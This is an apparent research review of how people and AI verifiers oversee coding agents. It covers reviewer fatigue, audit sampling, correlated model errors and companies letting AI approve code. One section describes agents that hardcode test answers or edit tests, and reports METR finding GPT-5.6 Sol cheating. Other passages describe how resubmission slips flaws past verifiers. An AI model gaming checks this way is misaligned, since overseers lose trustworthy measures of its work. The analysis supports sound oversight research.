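Those studies measured narrower things. In several, people who worked with AI accepted its mistakes. In another, experienced developers who supervised coding agents tended to trust that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. A study of essay writing found weaker brain connectivity in people who used a language model, and Mitchell and colleagues describe this finding as initial evidence. They also quote programmers who find supervising agents stultifying.

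Much of this evidence concerns people who use AI to do a task, not people who check its work. Someone who lets a model write an essay gets no practice at writing, but a reviewer who reads code critically every day may well get better at reading code. The evidence supports the claims that people lose skills they stop using and that attention fades during monotonous work, but it doesn't establish that months of careful oversight make a person worse at it. The fall from 17% to 5% in the permission study happened within single sessions, and a night's sleep might reverse it. A more direct test would follow two groups of reviewers for six months, one supervising agents and the other doing the work by hand, and give both the same planted errors to find at the start and at the end.

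Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Companies often treat a user's approval as a sign that an agent did well, and may train later versions on it. Tired users approve work that sounds confident and is easy to skim, so training would favour that kind of work, and the next users would have even less reason to look closely. This could happen without anyone intending it, as long as approval counts as success whether or not the user checked the work. The mechanism is plausible, but they don't measure it.

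People may learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this is harder with agents, because a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a long plan, which is harder to follow. They add that agents are improving too quickly for people to keep up. Even so, users may have partly adapted already. People who approve nearly every command but reject 39% of plans could be saving their effort for the decisions they understand. However, a harmless-looking plan can still lead to a dangerous command.

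### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

One way to keep reviewers thinking is to make them form a view before they see the machine's. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and similar designs on 199 people recruited online. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI correctly identified the ingredient to remove 75% of the time.

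Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to decide first and could then change their answer, or had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button. Buçinca and colleagues call such obstacles cognitive forcing functions. A further group had no AI at all. The table shows how people did at choosing which ingredient to remove:

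| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answer when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong answer | – | 64% | 48% |

The AI improved people's answers on average, but when it was wrong, it misled most of those who saw its suggestion immediately. Forcing people to think raised the share of right answers in those cases more than threefold, but they still did much worse than people who had never seen the suggestion.

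The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that deciding first is better than simply waiting. Users might not accept these designs, since participants tended to give the worst ratings to the ones that best protected them from the AI's mistakes. People who enjoy mental effort benefited more than others. All the participants were doing an unfamiliar task for about ten dollars an hour, so engineers reviewing code could respond differently.

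Before seeing what an agent proposes, a reviewer could write down which files and accounts the task should affect. This might take a minute, and would make it obvious if the agent proposed changing anything else. Working out the whole solution beforehand would be a stronger check, but would take nearly as long as doing the task without the agent.

### Planted errors

A firm can find out how attentive its reviewers are by planting known errors in the agents' work, as the permission study did once per tester. If the firm did this regularly, it could measure the share of planted errors that reviewers catch, which it can't get from a record of approvals. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers who miss errors could be given a break, a different task or retraining. Planting also makes errors more common, which may help reviewers stay alert.

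Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to make a computer fail more often just to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. She cited an experiment in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer only added to their workload. Distrust is less of a worry for reviewers, whose job is to be suspicious, provided that the firm removes every planted error before it can take effect.

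The planted errors also have to resemble the ones that agents make. A reviewer might spot every command that would erase a disk and still miss a subtle mistake in which customers can see which records. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that recording how well people review is a form of workplace surveillance. If managers use the results to decide on bonuses, reviewers may learn to look for planted errors instead of errors in general.

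### Fewer decisions and where to put them

Reviewers can also do better if they have less to review. Suppose a reviewer has an hour to check 240 requests from an agent, or 15 seconds for each. If the firm lets 234 through automatically, the reviewer can spend ten minutes on each of the other six. Ghanem predicts that when there are many actions to check, people who audit a sample of limited, reversible actions will catch more than people who approve every action. He presents this as an untested hypothesis.

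The firm then has to choose the six requests well. Ghanem proposes five criteria, applied here to a correction to a help page and the deletion of a customer database:

| Criterion | Correcting a help page | Deleting a customer database |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence: how bad would a mistake be? | Usually not very | Severe |
| Reversibility: how easily can someone undo it? | In minutes, by restoring the old page | Perhaps never, without a tested backup |
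| Time-criticality: must it happen before a person could review it? | No | No |
| Verifiability: can something independent of the agent check it? | Partly, since a tool can test the links but not every claim | Hardly, since no tool knows whether someone still needs the data |
| Adversarial exposure: could an attacker influence it? | Not easily, unless outsiders can suggest text | Possibly, if the request came from an email or a web page |

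In Ghanem's scheme, agents may act with full autonomy only if mistakes would be minor and quick to undo, an independent check exists, and attackers have little influence. The help page falls short only on the independent check, so agents may correct it within an action envelope without asking first. The deletion could do severe damage and has no good independent check, so an agent may recommend it, but a person must decide and carry it out.

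The same action can belong at different levels, depending on the circumstances. If the database is a disposable copy and the firm has tested its backup, agents could delete it within preset limits. If the help page tells nurses how to set the dose on a pump, a person should approve every change.

Ghanem considers reversibility the most important criterion, because it limits the damage an error can do. An action belongs in the envelope only if the firm can undo it before the damage becomes intolerable. Any action outside the envelope must wait for approval, and if it can't wait, the agent may not take it. For the help pages, an envelope might allow up to 20 changes a day, all within the documentation folder, with an easy way to restore old versions.

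Limits on an agent's permissions work only if they restrict what the agent can actually do. Python programs can delete files and send data elsewhere, but the users who allowed all of them may have thought they were approving one familiar tool. Blocking all access to the customer database is safer than listing the commands the agent may run.

People may also want to be asked about actions that are plainly part of the task. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment that compares approval of every action, decisions by a model, and rules that users write beforehand. The paper distinguishes actions that go beyond the task from actions a particular user wants to confirm. If someone asks an agent to book a ride to the airport, the booking is authorised, but they may still want to see the price first. A general classifier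 can't account for that preference unless the user has stated it.

### Auditing a random sample

Agents' actions inside an envelope still need auditing, and the size of the sample determines how much the audit can prove. If 1% of the results that agents put into use are flawed, the chance that *n* randomly chosen results are all sound is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% when *n* reaches 299. So if an auditor checks 299 random results and finds no flaw, the firm can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the results in use are flawed. The escape rate would then also be below 1%, because it divides the same flawed results by a total that includes rejected work.

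This assumes that the auditor catches every flaw. If the auditor catches only half, a flaw rate of 1% will look like 0.5%, and the firm needs 598 results with no detected flaw to reach the same conclusion. An auditor who caught 13.6%, like the testers in the permission study, would have to check about 2,200. Planting errors is one way to measure the auditor's catch rate.

At 20 minutes per result, 299 checks take about 100 hours, yet they cover only 3% of the changes at a firm whose agents make 10,000 a month. If the auditor finds one flaw, the firm can no longer claim a flaw rate below 1% from 299 checks. To allow for one flaw, it has to plan for 473 checks from the start.

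The average can also hide a problem in one kind of work. If 2% of changes affect passwords, a sample of 299 will contain only about six of those changes. Even if a third of all password changes were flawed, there would be a 9% chance that all six were sound. The firm should sample such changes separately and repeat the audit when it replaces the model.

Audits are much less useful against rare disasters. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one action in 10,000 is disastrous, an auditor would have to check nearly 30,000 actions and find no disasters. All of those actions would already have taken effect by then.

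## Experiments on AI systems that check AI work

An AI verifier could check all 10,000 of a firm's monthly changes, while a human auditor might manage a few hundred. That helps only if the verifier catches the errors the firm's agents make. Research on this question goes back to 1986, when Knight and Leveson published an experiment in which 27 programs failed together more often than chance would explain. Students at two universities had each written a program without talking to each other. Each program had to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor missile, and first had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their answers with a reference program's. Later analysis traced most of the shared failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in geometry.

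### The same program, written by agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the original specification to five coding agents, which ran 23 models between them, and asked for versions in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those then got all one million inputs right. Another 18 failed on between 100 and 1,000 inputs, and the worst failed on 10,469.

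Many of the faulty programs contained the same geometrical mistake. The programs were supposed to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. The faulty ones calculated the circle that passes through all three points, when they should have calculated the smallest circle that contains them. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), which lie almost in a line, the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. A program with this mistake would wrongly report that the points don't fit inside a circle of radius 8. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several companies' agents.

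Ron and colleagues then let the programs vote in threes, so that a trio failed only if at least two of its members did. The mean number of failures fell from about 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio, and the share with no failures rose from 56% of single programs to 68% of trios. They conclude that voting is useful even though the programs don't fail independently.

The fall in the mean overstates the benefit of voting. The worst program accounted for more than half of all the failures, and the other 47 failed on only about 173 inputs on average, so much of the gain came from outvoting one bad program. The trios that failed did so on about 416 inputs on average, and none failed on more than 419. Voting therefore removed most of the unusual mistakes, but when two of the three programs shared the common mistake, it won the vote.

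The 200 initial tests were a weak check on it, because a mistake that affects 419 inputs in a million has about an 8% chance of showing up in 200 random tests. A test written by someone who had thought of nearly straight lines would have caught it at once.

The experiment used one specification and one program from each combination of agent, model and language, so a second run would give somewhat different counts. The specification has also been in the research literature for decades, and some of the models may have trained on discussions of it.

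### What a vote can gain

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They collected five programs for each combination of 224 programming-contest problems, twelve models, five languages and three prompt styles. They dropped the programs that failed three basic tests, about two in five, because no sensible team would let them vote. They ran the rest on about 30 tests per problem.

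If two programs each fail 3 of 10 tests and fail independently, they will share 0.9 failures on average. On ordinary inputs, about two-thirds of the pairs shared significantly more failures than this type of calculation predicts. On edge cases, such as the largest input that a problem allows, 72% did. The calculation treats all tests as equally hard, so part of the excess comes from tests that are hard for every program, which is the mechanism Eckhardt and Lee described. Failures shared for this reason are just as harmful.

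Nogueira and colleagues define reliability as the chance that a program, or a group that votes, passes every test for a problem. It averaged 0.88 for single programs and 0.91 for groups of five. With independent failures it would have reached about 0.95, so the vote achieved 44% of the possible gain. The table shows how this share changes when the five programs have something in common:

| What the five programs have in common | Share of the possible gain achieved |
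|---|---|
| Same model | 24% |
| Same programming language | 37% |
| Same style of prompt | 42% |
| No restriction | 44% |

Using different models helps most. Simply asking a model for an unconventional solution made almost no difference to which tests its programs failed. Failures that looked different often had the same cause. On one problem about connected values in a grid, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most failed because they relied on totals, such as the size of the grid, and ignored how the values were arranged.

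No combination did better than the best model alone. The strongest pair of models reached a reliability of 0.97, while one of the two, GPT-OSS, reached 0.98 by itself. Similarly, in the missile experiment, all 11 admitted programs from OpenAI's Codex agent got every input right, so no vote could improve on them. A team would benefit from finding out which model is best at its tasks before paying for five.

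Contest problems are small and have one correct answer, and Nogueira and colleagues did not test the largest models. They argue that their problems are a favourable case, because real projects also have vague requirements that several models could misread in the same way. This is plausible, but they selected problems of medium difficulty, so the figures don't apply directly to work that is mostly routine.

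The pattern also appears outside programming. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions and found that, on average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer. A majority vote got 84.3% of the questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Yet at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. This suggests that instead of taking a vote among the models, a firm would do better to send a question to a person whenever they disagree. The only mistakes to escape review would then be those on which all 15 agreed, at most 1.6% of the questions. The amount of human review would depend on how often the 15 models disagree, which is probably quite often. Using only two or three models would reduce the number of questions people had to review, but more errors would be missed.

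### Models as judges

Writing and reviewing are different tasks, so a model may still notice another model's errors even if the programs they write fail together. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested judgement more directly in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They first needed to measure how similar two models' mistakes are without counting the models as similar just because both are accurate.

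Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly. If they err independently, they will be both right or both wrong on 68% of the questions. If the actual figure is 84%, halfway between 68% and 100%, their similarity is 0.5. Models that err independently score 0, and identical models score 1. The full measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives to each answer.

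Goel and colleagues had nine models mark 39 models' answers to difficult questions. The judges had no answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models that were more similar to it, even after adjusting for those models' accuracy on a multiple-choice version of the same questions. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, by 51% to 41%.

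This could happen without favouritism, because a judge that has no answer key has to rely on its own idea of the right answer and will tend to accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. In the probability model, that would make the covariance positive. An answer key, or a way to run the code, should weaken the effect.

After the adjustment for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was weaker for the larger, more capable judges (0.35 to 0.45) than for the smaller ones (0.60 to 0.65). But Goel and colleagues also found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each band. A more capable verifier may therefore be less biased toward models like itself but more likely to share the generator's mistakes.

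*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which covers up to 349 models, also found that more accurate models have more correlated errors. In one case, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has said that the models are related. A firm that bought one to check the other would have wrongly believed that the check was independent.

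The coding experiment seems to contradict this trend, because the strongest models there had the most distinctive failures. The results may differ because Nogueira and colleagues compared strong models with weak ones, which make simple errors that strong models avoid, whereas Goel and colleagues compared models of similar accuracy. The tasks also differed, and all of these models are well behind the best of late 2026. It is still unknown whether today's strongest generators and verifiers fail together more than their predecessors did, and the answer is important for closed loops.

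Goel and colleagues also point out that their findings are correlational. To show that similarity itself biases a judge, they would have to make a model less similar to others without making it worse, and nobody has a good method for that. In their training experiments, a stronger model that learned from a weaker model's answers improved more on tasks where the two made different mistakes.

### Do models prefer their own work?

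According to Ghanem's summary, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, a 2024 paper by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, found that models scored their own texts higher than human annotators did. The bias was stronger in models that were better at recognising their own writing.

A model may prefer its own text because that text is better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews later studies that address this possibility. Some used tasks with verifiable answers to separate bias from cases where the judge's own model family had done better. Others adjusted for quality and still found that judges prefer models from their own family.

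*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), however, finds no sign in results on "AI-AI bias" that AI judges prefer their own text, and points instead to a shared liking among models for model-written text. If that is right, a verifier from another company would have the same bias. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) finds that labels identifying a text's author can bias a judge's verdict in either direction. A firm can easily avoid this effect by removing the labels before review.

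### Finding and repairing real flaws

Most of these judges were marking exam answers. A firm that runs coding agents would rather know how many real flaws an AI reviewer finds. *Can AI find and repair insecure code?* describes a study of 2,315 pieces of code that GPT models had written for developers in ordinary use. The researchers ran several scanners over the code, checked the warnings by hand and confirmed 56 vulnerabilities. They then gave the affected files to three newer models:

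| Reviewer | Found, out of 56 | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 46 | 42 |
| GPT-5 | 44 | 44 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 45 | 43 |

These tests took place in September 2025. In October 2024, the detection and repair rate with an older model was only about 50%.

GPT models had written all the code, but Claude did not do clearly better than the two GPT reviewers. Claude should have had a clear advantage if models were very bad at spotting mistakes made by their own family. The sample is too small to rule out a modest difference, and the GPT reviewers were newer than the GPT models that wrote the code, but the result is still evidence against the strongest version of the worry about shared blind spots.

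The three reviewers missed 10, 12 and 11 of the 56 flaws. If they missed flaws independently, fewer than one would be expected to get past all three, compared with ten if they missed the same ones. The totals fit either case, and a firm deciding whether to pay for a second reviewer needs to know which is true.

The success rates are probably somewhat optimistic, because the study included only flaws that a scanner had flagged and so missed any that are hard for both scanners and models to detect. The models also raised false alarms. One file contained a single harmless line that wrote a message to an error log, and the models reported several possible vulnerabilities in it. A reviewer that often raises false alarms will either delay good work or train people to ignore its warnings.

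*Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) tested a setup closer to a closed loop. One model wrote Python programs, a second model and two conventional scanners looked for vulnerabilities, the first model made repairs, and the scanners checked again. The repairs introduced new vulnerabilities in 15–22% of cases, usually only one. Showing the scanners' findings to the model making the repairs reduced new vulnerabilities for three of the four models tested, which suggests that conventional tools help even when an AI reviewer is already checking the code.

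Repeated runs agreed with the most common verdict only about 81% of the time. This inconsistency is a particular problem when agents can resubmit their work. If a verifier approves a given flawed change one time in five, an agent that submits it three times, unaltered, has a 49% chance of getting it through. Small changes to the text can also change the verdict. In an older study by Ullah and co-authors, which Ghanem cites, renaming things in a program changed GPT-4's verdict in about one case in six, and adding unrelated library functions changed it in about one in four.

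### Work written to pass the check

In the errors described so far, the generator was attempting the task. An agent that gets credit for passing a check may instead find a way to pass without doing the task. If a test tries a function on five inputs, the agent can store the five expected answers and return those. It can also weaken the test if it has permission to edit the test file.

A verifier's measured error rate is a poor guide to how often it will miss errors that an agent has selected because they pass. It might miss 20% of ordinary errors, but it will miss nearly all of these. The problem can also grow as agents improve, because a more capable agent can find more ways around the same check.

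METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran into this problem in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, meaning how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate for this model ranges from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scores attempts in which the model cheated. Counting more of them as successes raises the estimate. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the upper figure shouldn't be taken literally. But a firm that looked only at passed checks would see something like the upper figure and might hand over work on that basis.

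METR could produce the lower figure because it knew which attempts involved cheating. A firm can also check how an agent did the work, as well as the result, and can keep the tests where the agent cannot read or change them. But hidden tests lose some of their value with use, because each time an agent resubmits its work and learns whether it passed, it also learns a little about what the tests contain.

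### Where automatic checking worked

The most impressive result for closed loops comes from the final of the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Automated systems had to find and repair vulnerabilities in real open-source software, and the rules barred human help. Ghanem reports that the finalists found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted (86%) and produced accepted patches for 68% of those they found. They also found 18 previously unknown flaws that nobody had planted, and patched 11 of them. The average cost was about $152 per task.

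The unplanned discoveries show that the systems could find real flaws as well as the kind the organisers planted. Nobody knows how many other real flaws they missed, so the 86% applies only to the planted ones.

Checking is unusually dependable for many flaws of this type. If a system claims that a certain input makes a program write outside its allotted memory, anyone can run the program on that input, and a conventional tool called a sanitiser will detect the bad memory access as it happens. The result doesn't depend on whether a language model finds the claim convincing, or whether the same model wrote the faulty code. Finding such an input may take a long search, but testing one takes seconds.

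Repairs can be checked in much the same way. The verifier can run the input again to see whether the fault is gone, then run the program's ordinary tests to see whether everything else still works. This check is weaker, because a patch could block one dangerous input but not a similar one, or disable a feature that no test covers. That may be one reason the systems were better at finding flaws than at patching them, though repair is also harder.

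Goel and colleagues likewise note that AI oversight has shown promise on tasks where checking a solution is easier than producing one. The permission classifier that stopped 89% of dangerous commands also had a fairly clear task. A firm can often test parts of an agent's work in this way, such as whether a program crashes, whether a file has the right format or whether two sets of accounts agree. The evidence supports removing the human check on those parts, provided the firm has measured what the automatic check misses.

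### Research projects and the people who knew the subject

Scientific research lies near the other extreme. In *Can AI Agents Conduct Open-Ended AI Research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and co-authors gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar outcome.

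Two projects is a very small sample. Even if such experts would accept three-quarters of these agents' projects, they would reject two out of two one time in 16. The original researchers had also spent months on their own approach, and may have been hard to please. In a fairer test, experts would judge a mix of projects by agents and human teams without knowing which were which.

A verifier that checked only whether the code ran and the experiments finished would presumably have passed both rejected projects. To reject them, it would have had to judge whether the experiments answered the question and whether the answer was worth having, and no clear signal like a crash settles either point.

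## Loops already running in software and AI research

Most of the closed loops that companies have described are in software, where tests are cheap to run and most changes are easy to undo. These companies typically let agents merge some kinds of changes alone and have people approve the rest.

The practice spread quickly during 2026. In March, Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* introduced an AI reviewer that commented on pull requests but did not approve them, because approval was "still a human call". The share of Anthropic's own pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after it began using the reviewer. More comments don't necessarily mean more faults found, but the 16% figure suggests human reviewers had been letting most changes through without much discussion. In November, Anthropic released Claude Ship, which can approve changes as well as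 comment on them.

### Claude Ship, step by step

Claude Ship consists of three agents. Code Review looks for faults, PR Steward repairs them, and Claude Approvals decides whether a change needs a person's approval. The last two were in beta at launch.

According to Osmani, when a programmer finishes a change and types "/ship", Claude saves the pending work, uploads it to GitHub, where the team keeps its code, and opens a pull request in the programmer's name. It reviews the change and fixes the faults it considers real. It then watches the pull request for up to seven days and deals with failed tests, conflicts and reviewers' comments. An administrator can also switch on Code Review and PR Steward for a whole repository, so they work on everyone's pull requests without the command.

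In Code Review, some agents examine a code change from several angles, and others try to refute their findings. Any findings they can't refute become comments on the pull request. After each repair, PR Steward posts a note on what it changed and how to undo it. A developer can stop PR Steward by replying.

Claude Approvals then applies the team's written policy, which can rely on Code Review's findings or on classifiers that the team describes in ordinary language.

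According to Spargo, in *Anthropic launches Claude Ship to let AI agents approve code*, GitHub can merge an approved change automatically, either as soon as it meets the team's conditions or through a queue. If the team uses such a setting and requires no human approval, a change can take effect without anyone reading it. The team can also choose whether the author's own approval counts as a human approval. If it does, the only person who approves a change may be the one who asked an agent to write it.

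PR Steward can't approve or merge anything, so the agent that repairs a change doesn't also approve it. But all three agents come from the same company, so dividing the jobs among them does little about blind spots they share.

Some of the product's limits make it harder for an agent to change its own rules or take orders from a stranger. The "/ship" command doesn't save changes to files that contain instructions for agents or look like they contain passwords, so the programmer has to save those changes separately. By default it reads comments only from the programmer, people with permission to edit the code, and Claude's own GitHub app. If the programmer adds another bot, Claude treats that bot's comments as claims to check against the code.

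Anthropic recommends that most customers start in an observe-only mode, in which Claude Approvals reports what it would have decided but approves nothing. Customers can see how often the agent disagrees with human reviewers, but they learn much less about how many flaws it would let through. If a team makes 200 changes in a month and 2% are flawed, a month's trial will include only about four flawed changes. An agent that misses half of all flaws would have a 6% chance of catching all four, and the human reviewers may not notice what it missed. Some customers may try it for only a month, because the credits Anthropic offers eligible companies, worth at least $10,000, expire after 30 days. They would learn more about how many flaws the agent misses if they planted errors during the trial.

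### How Anthropic's own programmers use it

*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang et al., 2026) describes how this works at Anthropic. Claude writes about 90% of the code for Claude Code. In a separate repository that much of the company shares, daily changes rose from about 2,500 in May to more than 30,000 in September. At the September rate, spending just five minutes reading each change would occupy more than 300 people full-time.

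The team wants most pull requests to involve at most one person, who can be the author, without an increase in incidents or reverts (merged changes that are later undone). It tracks how many people approve each pull request, how much they comment and how long the work waits for them. It also tracks reverts and incidents, because repairs could use up the time saved on review.

Before anyone opens a pull request, Claude runs the tests, and another agent reads the change without seeing the first agent's conversation. More tests, a bug search and a separate security review follow. In the bug search, some agents look for faults and others vote on each one. Any unresolved finding from the bug search or the security review blocks the merge.

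A classifier then decides how many people must approve the change. @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」*, a Japanese summary of the report, gives the three levels:

| Risk | Examples | Human approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, features for internal use, additions that the team can switch off | None, if the automatic reviews pass |
| Medium | Ordinary product changes, and sensitive parts such as the automatic updater | One |
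| High | The riskiest code and a few cases that always need two people | Two |

Another classifier can still send a change to a human reviewer when the risk level doesn't require one. So most low-risk changes skip human review, and all other changes still get it.

After a merge, new behaviour usually reaches Anthropic's employees before customers. The team can switch off many features without releasing a new version. The employees may well notice a fault, but they are at most on the loop unless the release waits for someone's approval.

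Claude Tag, an agent that employees talk to in the chat program Slack, now gets 65% of the team's product engineering changes merged, according to notes by Willison. People still review critical changes by hand and rely more on automatic review for the outer layers of the product. This division is sensible if the team can tell which changes are critical, but a change to an outer layer can look harmless and still expose a fault further in.

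Code review has also helped programmers learn what their colleagues are doing. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) discusses the team's claim that no member keeps a complete picture of the code in mind, or needs to. When people want to understand part of it, they ask Claude for an explanation, which takes a few minutes. In an anecdote from O'Reilly, one employee's Claude fixed a problem, and a colleague learned of the fix only through her own Claude.

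Even before AI, no programmer fully understood most large programs, but somebody usually understood each part, often because they had written or reviewed it. An explanation from Claude on request is a good substitute as long as it is correct. But if Claude misunderstood a requirement when it wrote the code, it may repeat the mistake when it explains it. The team would also find it harder to bring back human reviewers if Claude's reviews turned out to be poor.

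### What the company's figures leave open

From June to September, the number of merged pull requests to Claude Code more than doubled, while the share that the team reverted fell by more than 40%. This is the best published evidence that a company can greatly reduce human review without obvious damage. The Tech Portal points out that nobody outside Anthropic has checked the figures.

A lower share of reverted changes can still mean more failures. Suppose the team merged 1,000 changes in June and reverted 5% of them, then merged 2,000 in September and reverted 3%. The share fell by 40%, but the number of reverts rose from 50 to 60.

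Reverts are also only a rough measure of defects. They don't include problems the team fixes with another change, problems it handles by switching the feature off, or flaws nobody has noticed. If agents divide work into smaller pull requests, each contains less that could go wrong, so the share reverted falls even if the code is no better. Timing may matter too, unless the team counted reverts within a fixed period after each change. When the report came out on 15 October, changes from June had had four months to cause trouble, while changes from late September had had only a few weeks.

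A more basic problem is that the figures combine changes that nobody read with changes that one or two people approved, so they don't show what happened to the unread ones. Comparing the revert rate for low-risk changes before and after the team stopped requiring human approval would help. Even better, the team could send a random tenth of its low-risk changes to careful human reviewers and count the flaws that the automatic checks missed.

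Results elsewhere are less favourable. He et al. (July 2026) report that output among 802 developers rose to 2.09 times its baseline while the revert rate stayed flat, which implies about twice as many reverts. At Honeycomb, which makes tools for monitoring software, incidents rose about in line with the number of changes. Quality per change held up, but people had more failures to deal with. Whether that is a good trade depends on what the extra changes were worth and how bad the incidents were.

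Honeycomb limits the damage from each failure by releasing software about once an hour. On a typical workday it releases about 70 changes in 12 to 14 batches and reverts one to three of them. It can usually recover within an hour because the fix can go out in the next batch. Until then, every customer has the bad change. This is a minor problem if the change breaks a button, but a more serious bug could send thousands of wrong invoices or expose private records within that hour.

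There is also some evidence that Claude misses bugs when it checks Claude's work. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the developer paddo (2026) praises the Claude Code team's process but objects that all its AI reviewers are models from the same company. In paddo's own records, a different model reviewed 51 changes that Claude had already passed and reported a serious bug in 29 of them.

That is 57%, but the rate may not hold for all of Claude's reviews, because these are one developer's records and people tend to ask for a second opinion on difficult changes. Some of the reported bugs may have been false alarms. A second review by Claude might also have found many of the real ones, because a reviewer seldom finds everything in one pass. To separate these explanations, somebody would have to give the same changes to Claude again and to a different model, and check both sets of findings by hand.

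### Fifty rounds in one night

A single AI review can miss many faults. In one case from the Claude Code team, a pull request for an internal command-line tool went through more than 50 rounds of review and repair overnight. The reviewer found a few faults, the agent fixed them, and the reviewer then found a few more.

@IT reports that the engineers traced the history of the lines the reviewer kept objecting to and found that about 59% had been there since the first review. The reviewer could have objected to them then, but it found old problems only a few at a time. The agent presumably wrote the rest during the repairs, which would fit the earlier finding that automatic repairs often introduce new faults.

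A human author would probably have complained after the fifth round, or ignored the trivial comments. The team found that agents tend to act on every comment, however small, and that each response leads to another review. This exchange seems mostly to have wasted computing. But a long exchange also gives an agent more chances to find a version that passes for the wrong reasons, and people were presumably asleep during this one.

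The team changed its rules for repeat reviews, with these results for internal pull requests:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Passed after one round of review and repair | 65% | 78% |
| Needed five rounds or more | 8.9% | 1.5% |
| Average number of reviews | 2.08 | 1.32 |

These large improvements in speed don't show that the merged code got better, because a more lenient reviewer would produce the same pattern. To check for this, the team collects changes that caused incidents or had to be reverted, and engineers who know the code mark where each bug was. The AI reviewer works through this collection every day, and its score is measured whenever the team changes the reviewer's instructions, tools or model.

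This resembles Ghanem's proposal to measure a verifier on the flaws that its own generator produces. The collection is a better test than a set of textbook bugs because it contains real mistakes that got through, but it includes only those that somebody noticed. If Claude regularly makes an error that neither Claude nor the team recognises, the error won't be in the collection, and missing it won't lower the reviewer's score.

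Teams can also limit trivial comments directly. Anthropic's training material includes example instructions that allow an AI reviewer at most five minor points per review and have it give only the number of any others. This means fewer rounds of review, but the reviewer may leave out a point it wrongly judged to be minor.

### Other companies that let AI approve changes

John Wang (2026), in *Code review bottlenecks*, describes why Assembled, a company he co-founded, built an automatic reviewer that approves low-risk changes. Its engineers felt much faster with coding agents, but the company was merging only slightly more changes. The median wait for a first review had grown from 3.5 hours to more than 16, and some engineers had dozens of pull requests waiting. The economic models predict this bottleneck when generation gets cheaper and review doesn't.

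*How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* reports a similar step at Customer.io, where AI approves more than 60% of pull requests. The median time to merge was 3.5 hours before the system existed and is 33 minutes for the changes that AI approves. Some of that gain is probably because the AI sends complex changes to people, and the simpler ones it approves would have merged faster than the overall median anyway.

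At Intercom, which makes customer-service software, agents drive over 93% of pull requests, and AI approves more than 19% with no human reviewer. A merged change reaches customers after 12 minutes on average. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* argues that speed makes this process safer, because small changes are easier to check and undo. That is a good argument about faults that show up quickly, but if a change miscalculates a discount and nobody notices for a month, the error is no easier to undo for a small change than for a large one.

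A reader asked Intercom's Darragh whether agents would copy bad habits from existing code faster than people could. He agreed that this was a danger and said a company has to be clear about what good code looks like, in both generation and review. Using one guide for both should reduce ordinary inconsistency, but a mistake in the guide will then pass review, which is the shared-specification problem again.

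Vercel, which hosts websites, merges 58% of pull requests in its largest repository without human review, and says reverts did not rise. A classifier built on Google's Gemini reads each change with its title and description and gives it one of two labels. Changes labeled high-risk need human review.

The safety of this arrangement depends on how often the classifier mistakes a risky change for a safe one. If 5% of changes are risky and it mislabels a tenth of those, five changes in every 1,000 will be risky and unread. Relying on the agent's description may increase these errors, because an agent that has misunderstood its own change will describe it wrongly. A team could test this by running the classifier on the same changes with and without their descriptions.

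Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, also lets AI approve code. Its *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes AI reviewers that approve clean changes and block those with serious problems, across tens of thousands of proposed changes. The AI can also stop work that a person might have let through. Before this, engineers at the company often waited hours for a human reviewer to make a few remarks about variable names.

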